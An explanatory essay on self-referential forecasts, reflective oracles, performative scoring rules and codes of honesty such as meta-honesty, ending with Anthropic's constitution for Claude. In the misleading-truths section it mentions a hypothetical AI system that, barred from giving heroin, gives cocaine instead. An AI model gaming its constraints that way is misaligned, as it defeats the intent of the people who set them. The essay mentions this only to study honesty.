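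The argument fails more easily for the liar. If he would never say 12 when asked your weight, then 12 is also a false reply to the request, and you can't rely on his answer. He must also not be able to avoid giving a number by saying "Yellow". Mossel and Schreiber define this liar as never giving your true weight in answer to any question. Taken literally, that would stop him from saying 70 here, so the solution works only if the restriction applies just to direct questions about your weight.

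### Forecasts that change the result

Plato could make Socrates's statement true or false on his own, whereas the truth of a public forecast can depend on the decisions of thousands of people who hear it. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) discusses a standard example in which an economist predicts that there will be too much wheat and that its price will fall. Farmers believe him and plant less, so the price doesn't fall. He could adjust his forecast to allow for their reaction, but they would react to the new one too. Some people concluded from this regress that correct public forecasts of human behaviour might be impossible.

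In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and the economist Herbert Simon replied that a forecaster can look for a figure that will still be right after everyone has reacted to it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, writes the reaction as p = R(P), where P is the announced figure and p is the result. A correct forecast is a fixed point of R, a figure for which R(P) = P.

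Suppose an official must announce what share of a town will vote. Forecasts can lower turnout. According to *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a public signal can defeat itself if victory seems inevitable and the favoured side's supporters stay at home. Suppose turnout in this town is 0.8 minus half the announced share, P. If the official announces 0.8, turnout is only 0.4. Her forecast comes true only if P = 0.8 − P/2, which gives P ≈ 0.533, or about 53.3% of the town.

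She could also find this figure by adjusting her forecast repeatedly. Starting from 0.8, she would get 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.55 and so on, approaching 0.533. The philosopher Roger Buck thought that Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem depended on this kind of convergence. They replied in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) that he had misunderstood it. Convergence isn't necessary. In a town where turnout is 1 minus the announced share, adjustments starting from 0.8 alternate between 0.2 and 0.8 for ever, but an official who announces 0.5 at the start will be right.

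In general, if turnout varies *continuously* with the announced share, meaning that it never jumps, she can make an announcement that comes true. Turnout minus the announced share can't be negative when she announces 0, because turnout can't be below 0, and it can't be positive when she announces 1, because turnout can't be above 1. Since this difference never jumps either, it must be zero for some announcement from 0 to 1, so that announcement comes true. This is the simplest case of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which also covers forecasts of several quantities at once.

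### When no forecast comes true

Now suppose that turnout is 0.7 after any announcement below 0.5, and 0.3 after any other announcement. Whatever figure the official announces will be wrong, since any figure below 0.5 is too low and any other figure is too high. Her smallest possible error is 20 percentage points, which she gets by announcing 0.5. If she must announce one figure as a prediction, she is in the same position as the speaker who has to answer "yes" or "no".

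The argument for a correct forecast fails here because turnout jumps at 0.5. Harel accepts Grunberg and Modigliani's mathematics but argues that real reactions often aren't continuous. Earlier critics made a related objection to Simon's election example. The mathematician Karl Egil Aubert said in 1982 that Simon had no right to use continuous variables. John Barrow wrote in a 1998 letter to *Times Higher Education* that Brouwer's theorem cannot apply to choices because they are discrete. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* argues that the real burden of Simon's proof is sociological, not mathematical.

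The objection about discrete choices is correct, but it need not matter much in a large town. In the first example, if the town has 1,000 voters and the official announces that 533 will vote, the formula gives 533.5. The true figure must be a whole number, so she may be wrong by one person. In the second example, the jump makes her wrong by at least 200 people. As the sociological objection suggests, no theorem can settle whether real voters behave like those in the first town or the second.

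A single person's choice is discrete. If you tell a contrary child that he will raise his hand, he keeps it down, and if you tell him that he won't, he raises it. *Fixed points and free will* suggests announcing probabilities instead. If the probability of each act varies continuously with what you announce, some announcement is correct. For example, if the child's chance of raising his hand is always 1 minus the chance you announce, announcing 50% is correct. But if he always raises his hand when you announce less than 50%, and never otherwise, no announcement is correct.

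Even if a correct forecast exists, the official may be unable to find it. Palacio-Vera points out that the official must know how people will react, including how far they will believe her. Suppose that voters in the first town react half as strongly as she expects, so that turnout is 0.8 minus a quarter of the announced share. Her forecast of 53.3% then produces a turnout of about 66.7%, and she should have announced 64%. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless it relies on a very narrow class of data.

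### Conditions, ranges and coins

In the town where any single figure the official announces will be wrong, she can still describe how turnout depends on her announcement. She can truthfully say, "If I announce less than 50%, turnout will be 70%, and otherwise it will be 30%." *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) studies conditional forecasts, such as predictions of global temperature under different levels of air pollution. Conditional forecasts don't remove every difficulty, because people may react to them too. The official's statement gives the turnout for each figure she might announce, but not the turnout if voters hear only the conditional.

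She could instead announce a range. Suppose voters who hear a range behave as if they had heard one of the figures in it. Turnout will then be either 30% or 70%, so "between 30% and 70%" is true. "Between 0% and 100%" is also true, but useless. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) defines a set of values that is consistent with the effects of announcing it. The paper proves that this set always exists, is never empty, and isn't so wide as to be vacuous. If the forecast doesn't influence the result, the set contains only the usual single estimate.

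Randomising can also help, but only if the question is about a probability. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) consider programs that can consult an *oracle*, an idealised device that answers questions about what programs will do. A program can ask whether a given program returns 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle must answer "yes" if the probability is above p and "no" if it is below, but may answer randomly if it is exactly p. An oracle that meets these conditions is *reflective*, and it can answer questions about programs that consult it.

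One such program behaves like a liar sentence. It queries the oracle about whether its own probability of returning 1 is greater than 0.5, then returns 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if the answer is "no". Like the self-describing sentence in Christiano's 2013 draft, it must have a probability of exactly 0.5, because at any other value the oracle's answer would be certain and the program would always contradict it. At 0.5, the oracle may answer "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and the program then returns 1 half the time.

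Both answers are acceptable because "yes" means only that the probability is at least 0.5 and "no" means only that it is at most 0.5, so both are true when it is exactly 0.5. Tossing a coin would not help a speaker answer "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" truthfully, because that question is about her actual answer, and either reply would be false. A coin would work if "yes" meant that she had at least an even chance of saying "no", and "no" meant that she had at most an even chance.

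Fallenstein and colleagues use a generalisation of Brouwer's theorem, which allows a range of responses at one point, to prove that reflective oracles exist. The oracle's answer would otherwise jump from "no" to "yes" when the probability passes p. At exactly p, it may answer "yes" with any probability from 0 to 1, and this range fills in the jump. According to *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026), a reflective oracle can also be *limit computable*. A computer can then approach the oracle's behaviour through successive guesses, although it may never be able to determine how close it is.

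These oracles also help players who would otherwise reason about each other's reasoning forever. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) develops this use. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and otherwise the second wins. If each could predict the other's choice with certainty, no pair of choices would be stable, because the loser would always switch. Players who consult a reflective oracle each choose heads with probability 0.5. This is the game's *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

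### More than one true forecast

Suppose that voters in another town like to join in, so that turnout is 30% if the official announces a figure below 50% and 70% if she announces 50% or more. Forecasts of 30% and 70% would both be true, so the truth-only rule lets her make either. Her choice decides whether another 40% of the town votes, and the rule gives her no reason to prefer one result.

Bank runs can work the same way, because customers withdraw their money if they expect others to. Palacio-Vera uses the term *trackers* for people who act as they expect others to act. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster, a public forecast can be correct even when no private one can, because the announcement determines what people expect.

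Reflective oracles leave a similar choice. Suppose two drivers approach each other, and each wants to keep to the same side as the other. Both keeping left is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. Fallenstein and colleagues show that for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that leads the players to it. So one oracle leads both drivers to keep left and another leads both to keep right, and both oracles answer every question correctly.

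Rewarding the forecaster for accuracy is a poor way to settle the choice. Suppose a bank has a 50% chance of failing if she announces 50%, and a 90% chance if she announces 90%. A common scoring method, the quadratic score, gives her 1 minus the square of her error, counting failure as 1 and survival as 0. Her average score is 0.75 if she announces 50% and 0.91 if she announces 90%. Both forecasts are correct, but she scores better when the bank is more likely to fail, because the result is easier to predict.

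A reward for accuracy can favour a false forecast even when only one forecast would be true. Suppose the bank's chance of failing is 40% plus half the chance she announces. The only correct forecast is 80%, so the truth-only rule requires her to give it, and it earns her an average score of 0.84. If she says the bank is certain to fail, the real chance is 90%, so her forecast is false, but her average score is 0.90. The quadratic score is *strictly proper*, which means that a forecaster with no influence on the result does best by announcing her real estimate. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that every strictly proper score can favour a false forecast in this way when the forecaster does influence the result.

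## How do written codes of honesty handle questions about themselves?

People who write codes of honesty to live by have more reason to worry about the question "Would you lie to me?" than about liar sentences, which rarely worry them. To answer the question, a speaker has to describe her own rule. If the rule has exceptions, an honest answer reveals them, and it may also give away a secret that one of them was meant to protect.

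### The wizard's code

In *Meta-Honesty*, Yudkowsky (2018) describes a code he grew up with, which he calls the *wizard's code*. The name comes from Ursula K. Le Guin's novel *A Wizard of Earthsea*, in which wizards may withhold the truth but never state a falsehood. The short form of the code is "Don't say things that are literally false." The longer form forbids a speaker to say something she believes is literally false if people will probably go on thinking that she believes it. She may still quote other people and tell jokes, even ones that take the listener ten seconds to recognise.

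The longer form depends on both the speaker's beliefs and the audience. The logic teacher with a liar sentence on her board keeps the code, because none of her students will think she believes it. The code is slightly weaker than the belief rule, since it forbids only what the speaker believes to be false. A follower of Kripke, who believes neither the strengthened liar sentence nor its negation, may therefore assert either under the wizard's code, but not under the belief rule. She might still hold back if she asked whether each sentence was literally true, a habit that Yudkowsky counts among the code's benefits.

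Yudkowsky has never urged anyone else to follow the code, because it requires quick thinking and tolerant company. A person who feels terrible has to think of a true reply to "How are you?", such as "Getting along", before the silence becomes awkward.

He also cannot truthfully announce that he never says anything false, because he would lie to Nazis about Jews hidden in his attic. He expects that even extremely honest people would agree with him. Since he knows the announcement would be untrue, the code itself forbids him to make it, so he wants a rule that he can describe without breaking it.

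### Why not refuse to answer?

A speaker who won't lie can refuse to answer. The *Glomar reply*, "I can neither confirm nor deny", is named after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used in 1974 to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The CIA later refused to confirm or deny that it had records about the ship. Such a reply protects a secret only if the speaker also gives it when she has nothing to hide.

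Yudkowsky imagines that he spent last night helping to hide a man wanted for selling marijuana, and that a friend asks what he was doing. If he normally answers such questions, the friend can infer from a refusal that something happened. To prevent this, he would have to refuse on ordinary days too, and also refuse every other question that some possible version of himself might need to dodge. He could then hardly answer anything.

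To see how consistent a speaker would have to be, suppose he has a secret on one night in a thousand and always refuses to talk about those nights.

| Share of innocent nights she refuses to discuss | Chance that a refusal hides a secret |
|---|---|
| none | 100% |
| 10% | about 1% |
| 50% | about 0.2% |
| all | 0.1% |

Before she replies, the listener should think there is a 0.1% chance that she has a secret. To keep this figure unchanged, she must refuse to answer every time, which means she can never tell anyone how she spent an evening.

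Even if she always replied this way, it wouldn't help with strangers. Federal agents at the door wouldn't know her habit and would take her refusal as a reason to search the house. Yudkowsky thinks Glomar replies work for narrow subjects on which listeners expect them, such as which submarines carry nuclear weapons or who wrote an anonymous novel. Such replies fail when the speaker has to hide that she has a secret at all.

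### Three levels of honesty

Yudkowsky's alternative, *meta-honesty*, has two requirements. First, the speaker should be at least as honest as an unusually honest person. Second, if someone asks when she would lie, she should answer accurately, and she must never swear by her meta-honesty that she wouldn't lie in a situation where she would. Pace (2019), in *[Review] Meta-Honesty*, restates the second requirement as being absolutely honest about where you are likely to be honest and where you aren't.

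The code treats statements differently depending on what they are about:

| Level | Example | May she lie? | May she decline to answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statements | "I was at home last night" | only where an unusually honest person would, and where she would defend the lie in public | yes |
| Statements about when she would lie | "I would lie to protect a fugitive" | never | yes, and sometimes she should |
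| Statements about how that conversation is going | "I think your questions are fair" | never | she should never need to |

Suppose Yudkowsky says that he stayed at home last night, and a friend knows what he would lie about. The friend can conclude that he wasn't at the cinema, because he wouldn't lie about that. The friend can also rule out a secret date, because Yudkowsky would have said "Sorry, I can't tell you where I was." But the friend has no evidence that he wasn't hiding a fugitive, because he would have lied about that and said he was at home.

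Yudkowsky still considers the answer deceptive if he was hiding someone, because even a friend who knows his exceptions won't keep them all in mind. He therefore asks himself whether he would defend the lie to a person who had never heard of meta-honesty.

Each level of Yudkowsky's code is about the one below it, as in Tarski's hierarchy of truth. Tarski could keep his levels apart by giving each its own word for "true", but Yudkowsky can't, because a question about when someone would lie may also be an attempt to find out what that person has done.

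### The bank robbery

Suppose a detective asks the speaker "Would you lie about having robbed a bank?" If she has robbed one and intends to lie about it, the honest answer is "Yes". But if innocent people usually say "No", her "Yes" gives her away. She could protect herself by saying "No", but that would be a lie about when she would lie, which the code never permits.

Yudkowsky forbids people to use questions about an honesty code to find out particular facts. Anyone asked such a question for that purpose should decline to answer, whether or not they have anything to hide. He suggests standard replies such as "I should answer a more abstract version of that." Consistent refusal is practical because few people ask such questions, and those who use the code know to expect refusals.

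His own reply to the bank question is that either he did rob a bank and thinks it is all right to lie about that, or his answer is that he wouldn't ordinarily rob a bank, so the questioner must first explain what extraordinary circumstances drove him to it. Both an innocent man and a robber who thinks the lie is justified can say this truthfully.

He recommends a shorter reply, but it is less safe. It amounts to "Either this happened and I think it is okay to lie about it, or my guess is that I wouldn't lie." The table shows when the reply is true, assuming that she lies only if she thinks it is okay and that she guesses correctly.

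| | She would lie about it | She wouldn't lie about it |
|---|---|---|
| She robbed a bank | true | true |
| She didn't rob a bank | false | true |

An innocent speaker who would lie if she had robbed a bank can't truthfully give this reply. If everyone else gives it, a listener can rule out some innocent people but no robbers, so he should suspect the speaker slightly more than before. "I should answer a more abstract version of that" is better, because a speaker can truthfully say it in all four cases.

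Yudkowsky illustrates the longer procedure with a dialogue between characters from his Harry Potter fan fiction. Dumbledore asks Harry whether he would lie about having robbed Gringotts, the wizards' bank. Harry wonders whether the question is really about a recent prison break, and asks if Dumbledore suspects him of a robbery. He says he would answer freely if Dumbledore were deciding whether to trust him on a dangerous journey, but must be more guarded if Dumbledore is trying to catch him out. He then says that any situation strange enough to make him rob a bank would also have to make him willing to lie about it.

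When Dumbledore asks whether he would lie to protect an innocent fugitive, Harry immediately says yes. His answer describes his principles without revealing whether he has ever hidden anyone. Finally, Dumbledore announces that they are no longer being meta-honest, "only honest", and asks whether Harry took part in the prison break. Harry will neither confirm nor deny it. After the announcement, the absolute ban on lying no longer covers his answer, because the question is now about an ordinary fact.

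A speaker can also end the conversation by saying that she "irrevocably" worries about where it is going. The other person must then stop, and if he keeps pressing her, she may lie. She should say this whenever the questions would put pressure on someone with a secret, even if she has none herself. Whether she says it therefore depends on the questions, which both people can judge, and not on whether she has a secret. This helps to explain how Yudkowsky can demand complete openness about how the conversation is going, since an honest answer about that needn't reveal any ordinary secret.

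None of this proves that the speaker is following the code. If someone asks her "Would you lie in answer to this question?", she will say "No" whether she is honest or a practised liar, just as knights and knaves both say "I am a knight." Laboratorium's *How Not to Lie* (2001) finds the same difficulty in the claim "I am a poor liar." Someone who can't lie at all makes this claim truthfully, and a brilliant liar makes it falsely and is believed. A middling liar may blush while saying that he always blushes when he lies. People with any level of skill at lying can make the claim, so the listener can learn only from the blush. Yudkowsky accepts that everything said under his code is only as reliable as the person's claim to be meta-honest.

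### Is the code too complicated?

Yudkowsky worries that people will simplify his rule to "You may lie as long as you would admit it if somebody asked." That leaves out the requirement to be as honest as an unusually honest person. Without it, a swindler could follow the rule by openly saying that he lies whenever it pays. Yudkowsky therefore asks people never to discuss the rule without mentioning that first requirement.

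He also suspects that people take a prohibition seriously only if everyone treats it as absolute. A society may need to teach "Don't kill" without mentioning the exception for soldiers, and openly listing when lying is acceptable could weaken "Don't lie" in the same way. He published the proposal anyway because he thinks people will eventually need to be able to describe their rules accurately.

Some readers found that meta-honesty demands even more verbal skill than the wizard's code. One thought he could not remember and apply such a subtle policy without visibly pausing, and listeners often guess from his pauses that he has something unflattering to say. Another feared that people who knew the code's name but not its details would accuse one another of breaking it when they had only misunderstood each other. Yudkowsky can reply that hardly anyone will ever face the difficult questions,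 but then most people have little need for detailed rules about them.

### Misleading people with true sentences

Davis (2019), in *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful*, argues that it is a mistake to concentrate on unambiguous lies. A speaker who asks whether a statement is literally true might mean "Is it true as my listeners will understand it?" or "Is there some way of reading it that makes it true?" The first question is often hard to answer, while the answer to the second is nearly always yes. Someone who tells a study group "Look how far we've come today!" isn't lying, even though the group hasn't physically moved. But a person who says "Everybody knows that" to silence an objection can likewise claim he was obviously not speaking literally.

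Davis takes an example from Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, in which a government institute wants to discredit a new alloy that is better than steel. He imagines the young scientist who has to write the announcement and checks every sentence for literal truth. The scientist accepts the sentence that "it may be possible" that the metal will suddenly crack after heavy use, because that is literally true. The finished announcement frightens the public, although it contains no false sentences.

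He compares this to a familiar problem in AI safety. If programmers forbid a happiness-maximising system from giving people heroin, it may give them cocaine instead. Similarly, a person who has strong reasons to deceive but won't lie may become good at misleading people while feeling honest.

The full rule of meta-honesty partly answers the objection, because it covers the circumstances in which a person would "lie or mislead". Someone could ask the scientist whether he would write a misleading report to keep his job, and he would have to answer honestly or decline. But people who read the announcement in a newspaper have no chance to ask him. Davis also concedes that a ban on lying does some good, because an enemy who may only select damaging truths can do less harm than one who may make things up.

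### Lying about when one would lie

Some readers would also lie to a Gestapo officer about their code of honesty. One recommends telling him that you have taken a vow of absolute truthfulness since the time he read your essays, confessing to a minor crime, or saying whatever else will make him leave.

Yudkowsky has the character Harry give the main argument against lying to enemies about when one lies. If Harry were willing to do this, his friends couldn't trust him either, because he might secretly have decided that they were enemies.

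He also invents a Gestapo officer who has studied meta-honesty. The officer questions a man about his code and then orders a search of his attic. If the man had sworn that he would certainly never lie about hiding Jews, the officer would have sent twice as many men, because an innocent person who knew the code would have avoided the question. The man admits that he bent a rule by not declaring an irrevocable worry and ending the conversation, and explains that he didn't want the officer to shoot him.

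The officer's reasoning works only for someone who knows the code and expects others to follow it. With anyone else, a confident lie might well succeed. Harry's argument is stronger, but it gives people a reason to keep the rule only if they want others to trust what they say about themselves. Yudkowsky accepts that his rule could cost a life in some bizarre situation, but considers such a situation too unlikely to matter.

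In a later discussion, a reader proposed "honesty that is also closed under reflection". Under this rule, the speaker is highly honest about everything, including her own honesty, but may lie about any of it in an extreme emergency. The rule is simpler because it sets the same standard at every level. But a listener who asks when she would lie must wonder whether her answer is one of the exceptions. If he asks about that, her next answer might also be an exception, and so on. Yudkowsky stops this regress by allowing no exceptions once the conversation turns to when she would lie.

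### Four years of practice

In *Reflections on 4 years of meta honesty*, the pseudonymous writer GradientDissenter (2025) describes trying to follow the code strictly. The writer stopped telling many habitual lies, such as invented excuses for being late. But people clearly gave the writer's words more weight because of the policy only about four times. The writer would pay less than a thousand dollars for the known benefits.

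Almost nobody asked when the writer would lie. Most of those who did had just heard about the code and were testing it for fun, with questions such as "Would you tell me if you murdered someone?" The writer remembers only one serious question, about whether some acquaintances had known of another group's bad behaviour. Yudkowsky expected such questions to be rare, and they were, so the experiment hardly tested his rules against probing.

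The hardest part was predicting one's own behaviour. A person may sincerely say "I would never lie about that" and then do so years later, in circumstances she hadn't imagined. Yudkowsky's rule forbids her to swear that she wouldn't lie in a situation where she would, so even an honest mistake about her future conduct seems to break it. She can sometimes avoid this by keeping her word when the situation arises. The writer usually gave noncommittal answers for this reason, and thinks a person without the code might have felt free to say something more informative.

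Everyday speech can also shift without warning from ordinary statements to statements about honesty. In a reply to a reader, the writer avoids saying "You're the best. I mean it." The first sentence is an ordinary compliment that is not literally true, but the second sounds like a claim that the first was honest. Someone who allows herself white lies in ordinary statements could break the stricter rule for statements about honesty by adding "I mean it."

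GradientDissenter doesn't recommend meta-honesty to most people, and suggests that listing one's lies each day might do more good. The essay also mentions, as the code seems to require, that its writer would lie about all this in some cases, so readers have to treat it as one person's account, with no independent check.

### Saying what kind of thing you leave out

*The Onion Test for Personal and Institutional Honesty* (Messinger and Critch, 2022) proposes a test that applies to silence as well as speech. It compares a person or organisation to an onion, with more private information in the inner layers. The person or organisation may hide what is in the inner layers but must not use the outer ones to mislead people about it. Someone who gets to know them better may learn new facts but shouldn't be shocked by the *kind* of fact.

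Someone who says "I usually treat my health information as private" passes the test if she later reveals that she has gout and diabetes, but fails if she turns out to deal cocaine. A person who asks "Is it ok if I take notes?" fails if he then mocks the conversation in a group chat, even though he never said he wouldn't.

The test would catch the announcement about the alloy, which misleads readers about the test results behind it. It works less well when the existence of a secret must also be kept secret. If Alice asks whether you have plans for her birthday, "I do, but I can't tell you what they are" passes the test and may ruin a surprise party. Messinger expects that some situations will call for more concealment than the test allows. To pass it, a speaker must also imagine what else might lie behind her words, as she must when giving a consistent Glomar reply.

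Whether a revelation shocks people depends on what they expected. If someone keeps her finances private, one friend may assume she is poor and another that she is rich, though she misled neither. Critics of the test also point out that a speaker can excuse almost anything by saying people ought to have expected it. The test therefore needs some agreement about what people normally keep private.

Critch reports that he hasn't told a lie since he began using this model in 2008. This is an ordinary claim about his past as long as it doesn't also apply to itself.

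### The courtroom oath

A commenter on GradientDissenter's essay sometimes asks friends to swear on their honour that a story is true. Some refuse because they have a policy of not giving in to such questions. Courts are less willing to accept a refusal, and witnesses in English-speaking countries traditionally swear to tell "the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth".

Nobody could keep an oath to tell the whole truth and nothing but the truth if it were taken literally. A witness who says "I will never say this sentence in court" while in court has said something false, and a witness who never says it there has left out a truth. The printed list of permitted statements failed for the same reason.

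Courts avoid the problem because a witness has to answer only the questions lawyers ask her, and the judge can disallow unfair ones. The oath also doesn't refer to itself, since "I do" is a promise about the testimony that follows. If a lawyer later asks "Has everything you have told this court been true?", the question is about earlier answers, so "Yes" needn't be a truth-teller sentence.

Perjury law requires less of a witness than the oath does. American federal law punishes a witness who states under oath something she does not believe, so an honest mistake is not perjury. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked the film producer Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston truthfully answered that his company had once had one, but didn't mention his own past account. The Supreme Court held that a literally true but misleading answer isn't perjury,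 because the lawyer can ask a follow-up question. The lawyer is therefore left to deal with the problem that Davis finds in the wizard's code.

American courts also remedy selective silence by limiting what listeners may infer from it. A prosecutor may not invite the jury to treat a defendant's refusal to testify as evidence of guilt. This protection doesn't depend on innocent people staying silent too, but it can't stop a juror from privately inferring guilt.

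### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, publishes a *constitution* that describes how it wants Claude to behave. The January 2026 version treats dishonesty almost as strictly as the things it prohibits absolutely. Claude should basically never lie to people or actively deceive them, and this includes white lies and false impressions deliberately created with technically true statements. The scientist's announcement about the alloy would therefore break this rule, although it satisfies a literal reading of the wizard's code.

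Claude's honesty rules apply only to sincere assertions. Claude isn't lying when it brainstorms, argues one side of a question, writes a persuasive essay or plays a role the user has set up. It can therefore write a liar sentence in a logic lesson without asserting it, as a teacher does at the board.

A business that builds a product on Claude usually gives it written instructions, called a *system prompt*, and may want to keep them private. Claude may decline to reveal them or to say which model the product uses, but it should not deny that it is Claude or suggest that it is a different model. The business may also give Claude another name and personality, though Claude must never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely and directly asks.

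Like the wizard's code, these provisions permit silence but not denial. A refusal may show the user that confidential instructions exist, even if it doesn't reveal their contents. A Glomar reply would hide their existence only if Claude also gave it when it had no instructions to protect.

The constitution does not absolutely prohibit lying, so Claude couldn't cite it as a guarantee that it never lies. If a user asks, Claude can accurately report the standard Anthropic has set. To find out how well Claude meets that standard, the user would have to look at evidence of what it says.
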